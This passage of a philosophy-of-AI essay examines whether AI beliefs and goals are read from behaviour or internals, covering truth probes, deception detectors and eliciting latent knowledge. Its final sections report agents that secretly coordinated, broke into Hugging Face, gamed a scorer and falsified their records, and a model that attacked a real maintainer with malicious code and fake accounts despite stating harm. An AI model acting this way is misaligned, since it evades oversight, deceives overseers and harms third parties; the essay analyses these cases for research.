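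An experimenter can still define such a variable, which is 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ agree. With the input (0, 0, 1, 0), *D*₁ is 1 and *D*₂ is 0, so the new variable is 0, which is correct because the second pair differs. She can even "set" it to 1 by making *D*₂ ignore the second pair and copy *D*₁. If we allow translations like this, the original three-step circuit is an abstraction of the second circuit too.

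Geiger and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that a network that solves a task has every algorithm for that task as an abstraction, if any translation between the network's states and the algorithm's states is allowed. The proof requires the network to be large enough and its layers not to lose much information. This result is harder to dismiss than Searle's claim that his wall is running WordStar, because the translations preserve the effects of interventions.

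Geiger and colleagues respond that for one fixed task, any abstraction that lets us control a network may explain it well enough. But researchers usually want to predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child passes the test with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the three-step circuit, we should expect her to pass with shapes and arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. An artificial translation fitted to the old inputs gives us no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables found by simple linear translations helped predict whether a language model would get new versions of a task right, such as questions about prices in a different currency.

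This is a sensible way to choose between interpretations, but it may sometimes leave more than one. Williams and colleagues argue that there need not be a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Some methods find either one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on the settings researchers choose, and both divisions may be useful for different purposes, just as biologists study both organs and cells. This is plausible for broad and narrow descriptions of the same thing, but it is harder to accept that our purposes could determine whether a network checks the second pair.

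### Text or the world?

Geiger and colleagues assumed that the inputs already had content. A language model's inputs are text, so when it outputs "Warsaw" in response to a question about Poland's capital, its internal states might represent a city or only facts about which words tend to follow which. Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy the conditions of each. But even if a model satisfies a theory's conditions for representing something, it could still be unclear what the model represents.

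One family of theories bases content on structural correspondence, as O'Brien did with the bending strip in a thermostat. Researchers have found many such correspondences in language models. For example, words for similar colours produce similar activations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that a correspondence is not enough for content. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model that tracked only the use of the words would show the same correspondence.

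Williams therefore asks whether later processing responds to the relations between activations, and whether the model succeeds because those relations match something in the world. There is some evidence that later processing does respond to them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to its activations. Adding the same list in other contexts made "Beijing" more likely after "China" and "Mogadishu" more likely after "Somalia", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

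Williams uses the model's training history to determine what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but few people had heard. A model that had learned only to predict text would be right to answer "Warsaw", because that would still be the most likely next word. Developers often train models further by asking people to rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, then adjusting the weights to produce answers that score well. For a model trained this way, Williams thinks "Warsaw" would be a failure, because its training favoured true answers for being true.

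That last step is doubtful. Raters can reward only what seems true to them, so if they too thought Warsaw was still the capital, they would have rewarded the wrong answer. The training history fits "what raters accept" at least as well as "what is true". This is the disjunction problem again, in a system whose history we know in unusual detail.

Williams also accepts that a model trained only to predict text might represent real capitals as a means of predicting words. Real capitals don't always match the most common pairings of words. For example, people often mention Australia together with Sydney, although its capital is Canberra. Williams therefore proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the common pairings, and seeing which adjustment helps the model more. The nearest existing experiment, by Chen and colleagues in 2023, pushed the activations for city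 names away from the cities' real coordinates. The models became worse at naming the country each city was in. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare this with changes to the word statistics, and they scored the answers by geography although the models had learned only to predict text.

Other theories base a state's content on how later parts of the system use it. Landau and Keren recommend studying this use in language models, because what produces a state doesn't fix its content by itself. Theories based on use have an advantage over those based on history if someone produces exactly the same weights as a trained network's by chance. The accidental network would give the same outputs and respond the same way to every intervention, but if content depends on training, its states would have none. Landau and Keren note that Shea accepts a similar verdict about a man created by lightning, who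 would acquire content only as he learned from experience. A network with fixed weights might never acquire any.

But how a network uses a state doesn't settle the state's content either. Othello-GPT's later layers treat one pattern as the rules require for "mine" and another as they require for "yours". They would do the same if the patterns stood for the pieces in another game with the same structure. The patterns' connection to Othello comes from the network's history, because its training data came from Othello games. The most promising theories therefore combine use with history, as Shea's does, and accept that a state's content may depend on facts that don't affect the network's next output.

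Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that any of these theories explains how a system comes to represent things. Wu distinguishes states that only encode statistical patterns from states that a system uses with sensitivity to what they are about, and thinks it is unclear whether language models have the second kind. The distinction is hard to apply. A network's later layers respond only to numbers, just as neurons respond only to signals from other neurons. If being sensitive to content means more than responding appropriately to the physical states that carry it, brains may not qualify either.

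## Should an AI system's beliefs and goals be read from its behaviour or its internals?

Suppose researchers find a pattern in a language model's activations that occurs whenever the model processes the proposition that a bridge will collapse. The model might believe that the bridge will collapse, want it to collapse, or only be supposing that it will, to work out how many people to evacuate. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding an AI system requires discovering its attitudes as well as its concepts. Concepts alone don't even identify a proposition, since "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether the system represents an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them.

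Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. If someone asked a model whether to move a picnic indoors, the log might show the goal of giving good advice, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.7 that it will rain, the supposition that the picnic stays outside, and the conclusion that the food would get wet. A full log would also include inactive beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, these beliefs would be in the weights, so someone who looked only at activations would miss them.

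Many people doubt that AI systems have minds, and therefore that they believe anything. Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute by allowing "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. In later work he introduced "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing it, whether or not it really does. This is close to Dennett's test for belief, but Chalmers doesn't take passing it to be enough for belief. The term is useful to anyone who only wants to predict behaviour. But Block's look-up machine has quasi-beliefs too, so we can't learn how a system works by attributing them to it.

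Lewis's interpreter could use every physical fact about the person being interpreted, while Davidson's had only the person's behaviour and circumstances. Nobody has ever had all the physical facts about a person, but researchers have something like them for neural networks, so they have to decide what to do with that evidence.

### Four conditions on belief

Goldstein and Levinstein think internal evidence is especially valuable for language models because behavioural evidence is much more limited for these models than for people, while "we have perfect internal access" to them (quoted in Friedman and Duede, 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*). The claim about behavioural evidence was truer of chatbots than it is of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, sometimes for days.

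Finding a representation is not yet finding a belief. In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as one:

1. **Accuracy:** states of this kind are generally true where we would expect the system to know the truth.
2. **Coherence:** they fit together, so that a system that represents "it is raining" as true does not also represent "it is not raining" as true.
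3. **Uniformity:** they work in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
4. **Use:** the system uses them to produce its output.

Only the last condition is directly about what the state causes. Davidson's interpreter applied standards of accuracy and coherence to a speaker, and Herrmann and Levinstein apply them to activations. So looking for beliefs inside a network still relies on assumptions about what a reasonable system would believe. But an experiment can then test whether a state chosen this way has any effects, as in Rescorla's example from vision.

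### Sentences with "not"

To look for a state that meets these conditions, researchers often train a probe to tell true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such a probe with some success, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it did not generalise to negated sentences.

Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests how this can happen. They found two directions in the space of activations that help to separate true sentences from false ones. Along the first, true sentences are always on the same side. Along the second, the sides switch when the sentence contains "not". A made-up example with one number for each direction shows the effect:

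| Sentence | Activations | Both added | First only |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is bigger than the Vatican (true) | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Russia is smaller than Hungary (false) | −1, −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Russia is not smaller than Hungary (true) | 1, −2 | −1 | 1 |
| China is not bigger than the Vatican (false) | −1, 2 | 1 | −1 |

A probe that adds the two numbers and answers "true" if the total is positive is right about the first two sentences and wrong about the other two. If its training data contained no negations, the researchers would have had no sign of these errors. A probe that uses only the first number is right about all four. According to Friedman and Duede, the first direction also works for new statements and unfamiliar topics.

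Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that large enough models separate true statements from false ones linearly, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others. They could also make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse, by changing its activations. This is good evidence for accuracy and uniformity, but Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence about use unclear. One reason for caution is that a model might use a state when labelling sentences "true" or "false" but not when deciding what to do.

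Even a probe that handles negation may be detecting something other than truth. Friedman and Duede point out that "widely believed by experts" and "common knowledge" would fit most of the same labels. The labels also don't record what the model believes. If a model has false beliefs about 10 sentences out of 100, a perfect detector of its beliefs would match the labels only 90 times. A probe that matched them 95 times would score higher, but it would be wrong about the model's beliefs in at least five cases.

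### Reading attitudes from behaviour

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked in 2024 whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. A library passes on what its authors meant, and even a new sentence from a model might get its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. But a model can make up a name for something new, such as a character it has just invented. No earlier author used the name for that character, so it is hard to see how the name could inherit its reference from one.

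Lederman and Mahowald note that it would be easy to explain how language models produce new names if the models had beliefs, desires and intentions. An interpretationist can say that they do, provided that this hypothesis explains their behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, and they do not claim that models are conscious or intelligent, so their conclusion is modest. It is attractive if you already accept interpretationism, but Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, could also produce a new name if its programmers had put one in the table.

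Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have a full range of mental states and that nobody can discover them by studying low-level computational details. They start with ordinary observations, such as that a model answers questions. Answering a question correctly normally requires knowing the answer, and knowing something requires believing it. A sceptic will reply that the model only produces text that we can use as an answer, so the argument assumes much of what it sets out to prove.

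Their claim about internals is partly right, because we recognise a state as a belief only by its connections to what the system takes in and does. But internals can at least be evidence against attributing a belief. If a model seemed to know a lot of geography, but engineers opened it and found Block's table of conversations, many people would withdraw the attribution, as Dennett said we would if we discovered that some "people" were puppets.

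Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that language models have the intentions needed to mean something. The best-known version of this requirement comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something by a remark if she intends it to affect her listeners partly through their recognising that intention. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the invented name refers to a character only because readers take it that way. A model's fluency doesn't refute them, because they can accept everything about its sentences and still deny that any intention produced them. To settle the matter, we would need evidence of intentions that doesn't assume the model means what it says.

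### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede argue that probing can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, even if one doesn't believe it. For example, someone organising an outdoor wedding may think it will probably stay dry but plan as though it will rain, because a downpour would ruin the day. This acceptance guides the organiser's actions, fits with their other plans and could concern any subject, so it would meet most of the conditions for belief.

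Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell them apart, an observer has to change the person's situation. Suppose someone is planning a wedding on the assumption that it will rain. If a new forecast says that rain is more likely, her belief should change. If the wedding moves to a date when she can cheaply hire a tent at the last minute, she may stop planning for rain, although her evidence about the weather is the same. A probe trained on a fixed list of true and false sentences can't reveal this difference, because the stakes never change.

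This is a good objection to the usual choice of data, but it doesn't show that behaviour is better evidence than internals. A researcher could vary the forecast and the cost of a tent while recording a model's activations, and see which changes the probe detects. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour in many contexts. They doubt only that anyone yet knows how to design data that would let a probe draw such fine distinctions.

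On another view, beliefs are fragmented, so someone may have access to a belief in one context but not in another. A person might not be able to say which letter is to the left of "G" on a keyboard, yet type "F" without hesitation. If models are like this, a probe that works while a model answers questions may not show what guides the model during a long task.

### Can researchers find a goal?

Goals are harder to look for than beliefs, because researchers can't label sentences "wanted" and "not wanted" as they can label them true and false. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever rely on a list of features that usually go together in a desire. A system that desires something tends to act in ways it believes will bring that thing about, take pleasure in the prospect, think it good, and notice information relevant to it. The system need not have every feature, so a model that felt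 no pleasure could still have desires. To check for several of these features, researchers have to watch what the system does when it has options.

There is better internal evidence about something like an intention. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of its Claude models wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already included a pattern for "rabbit", the word that would end that line. When the researchers suppressed this pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". So the model seems to have chosen the final word first and then written a line that led to it.

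Iwan Williams compared such findings with what philosophers expect of intentions. An intention has the function of making the world match its content, can be about the future, and leaves open how that content will be achieved. It also involves commitment, so someone who intends to take the train doesn't keep reconsidering, and makes other plans that fit with it. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams thinks the evidence supports some of these conditions but not all. One couplet could hardly show commitment, which depends on how a system responds when circumstances change or another option becomes more attractive.

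### What a lie detector has to know

Companies would like to detect when a model is trying to deceive them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. To test whether a detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Labelling them requires knowing what the model believes and is trying to do, which is what the researchers hoped to learn from the detector.

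Behaviour can mislead without any aim to mislead. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out and play. Perhaps it anticipates what its owner will think, or perhaps it has only learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

One example is a language model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided on them. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The summaries could be the same whether the model planned to hide its reasons or had simply acquired a habit of using harsher words for some people.

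Researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional situation that encourages it to deceive. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a deceptive character. An actor who says "I never touched the money" on stage is not lying, even though the sentence is false and he knows it. A detector trained on such examples might learn to recognise acting and miss real lies.

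A prompt can also change what a model believes. Suppose an instruction says that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, and the model then tells a user that the capital is Kraków. The model is being honest if it believed the instruction, but not if it still believes that the capital is Warsaw. Answering "Warsaw" in another conversation doesn't settle which it believes in this one, because it hadn't been told about the move there.

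Some researchers try to avoid the question of intent by detecting only statements that the model believes to be false. This narrows the problem, but they still have to know what the model believes. Another option is to use its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out while working on a task. Smith and colleagues think this is a sound way to label examples from current models but may not remain one. The most promising method they discuss, which also works for the dog, is to change the situation slightly and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model were planning to deceive.

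Because of these difficulties, a high score on today's tests is weak evidence that a detector would catch a model with a real plan to deceive. Role-play can still cause real harm, since a model playing a criminal could empty someone's bank account if it had access to it.

### Training a system to report what it knows

Developers might train a system to report its beliefs honestly instead of trying to detect its lies. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on such training. They imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same measurements but can't observe whether the sun was shining, so they can't check whether the AI's answers about sunshine are true.

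Suppose the developers judge an AI's answers about the sun by what the measurements suggest to them, and that their judgement is always correct during training. A system that reports its own best guess about the sun could earn full marks, and so could one that predicts what the developers will count as correct. Their answers would differ only later, for example if a faulty thermometer misled the developers but not the AI. The problem resembles Kripke's, in which every sum a person has done fits both plus and quus.

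The theorem says that no training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. It depends on several assumptions:

- The system has beliefs, and a causal model of its environment can represent them.
- The developers can base their feedback only on what they observe.
- The training does not favour one "robustly capable" system over another. A system is robustly capable if it acts in the best way, by the standard it was trained on, however conditions change.

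The result is therefore compatible with training producing an honest system, but it does not establish how likely this is. The third assumption would fail if training favoured simpler systems and honest systems were simpler. The theorem also does not cover feedback that depends on a system's internals, which is a reason to keep working on probes.

The theorem does not refute interpretationism, though. The two weather systems behave in the same way during training, but not in every possible situation. An interpretationist can say that their beliefs or aims differ because they would behave differently if the thermometer failed. Friedl and colleagues show that the behaviour developers see and reward may be too small a sample to determine a system's beliefs or aims.

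### Why did the agents join a break-in?

Two investigations in 2026 had to explain real actions by AI agents in terms of belief and motive. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

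About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, which they were not supposed to do, and about 700 of them joined the break-in. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. They had quickly worked out the answers, but believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. Many hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

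The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read the records. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. A scorer that doesn't exist can't cause anything, so to explain why the agents kept going, we have to mention how they represented the test. The same false belief also makes sense of other things they did, such as trying to falsify the records of their own actions. In Dennett's terms, attributing this belief to them picks out a real pattern.

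It is less clear which motive led them to join. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model go through the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the reasons they gave. It tagged an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in finding solutions or other agents' work in 89, so at least 86 were tagged with both. This raises Davidson's problem again, because an agent can have two good reasons and act on only one. The AI model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%, but the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

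Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass. Several wrote of helping their "peers", which suggests a further goal. But one researcher noted that the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate, and they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An agent following instructions could write much the same thing as one that wanted to help.

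The investigators might have been able to separate these explanations with an experiment. They could have told some agents that the scorer checked only the final answer, to see whether they still joined, or they could have removed the requests from other agents. But they had no access to the model that ran most of the agents. Their account of the false belief is convincing because it explains so much, but their ranking of the motives is closer to an informed guess.

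### Telling a model that its target was real

The second investigation did include an experiment. Also in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

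The model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it believed this, correcting that factual mistake should have stopped it. In its first report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. They took the summary the model used to keep track of its work, cut it off just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

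The added information changed the model's statements but not its actions. With about four additions, more than half of its responses stated that an attack would cause harm and was outside its task, but even with all 16 it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 samples, so we can't explain the earlier result by supposing that it ignored the whole summary.

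If Jim had agreed with Jane that the coffee pot was empty and walked to the kitchen anyway, we would have concluded that a belief about coffee wasn't his reason for going. By the same reasoning, the belief that the target was simulated was not the deciding factor in the attack, and the model's statements of that belief look more like excuses than reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

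However, if the model's beliefs are fragmented, the information may have changed the belief it uses to answer questions but not the one it uses in the middle of a long task. In that case the researchers never changed the belief that mattered, so their result doesn't show that this belief had no effect on behaviour. A good probe for "this person is real" could help decide between the two explanations if researchers read it while the model was attacking. But they would have to train it on cases where they already knew what the model believed during a task, which is the difficulty Smith and colleagues describe.

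The replay is further complicated because its targets really were simulated. If the model suspected this, it was right, whatever it said when asked. The researchers excluded one model, GPT-6 Astra, from this part of the study because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation. They still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence that something is wrong with a model, because some models also say they are in a simulation when they are not.

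Mythos 5 was not the only model to say one thing and do another. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between words and actions when asked only whether the maintainer was real. Anyone who had inferred these models' beliefs from their answers would have wrongly predicted their actions. The answers are behaviour too, so an interpretationist has to fit both the answers and the attacks into one account of what the model believes and wants. The 16 additions fit better with an account on which Mythos 5 put completing the task ahead of avoiding harm than with one on which it was simply mistaken about who was real.
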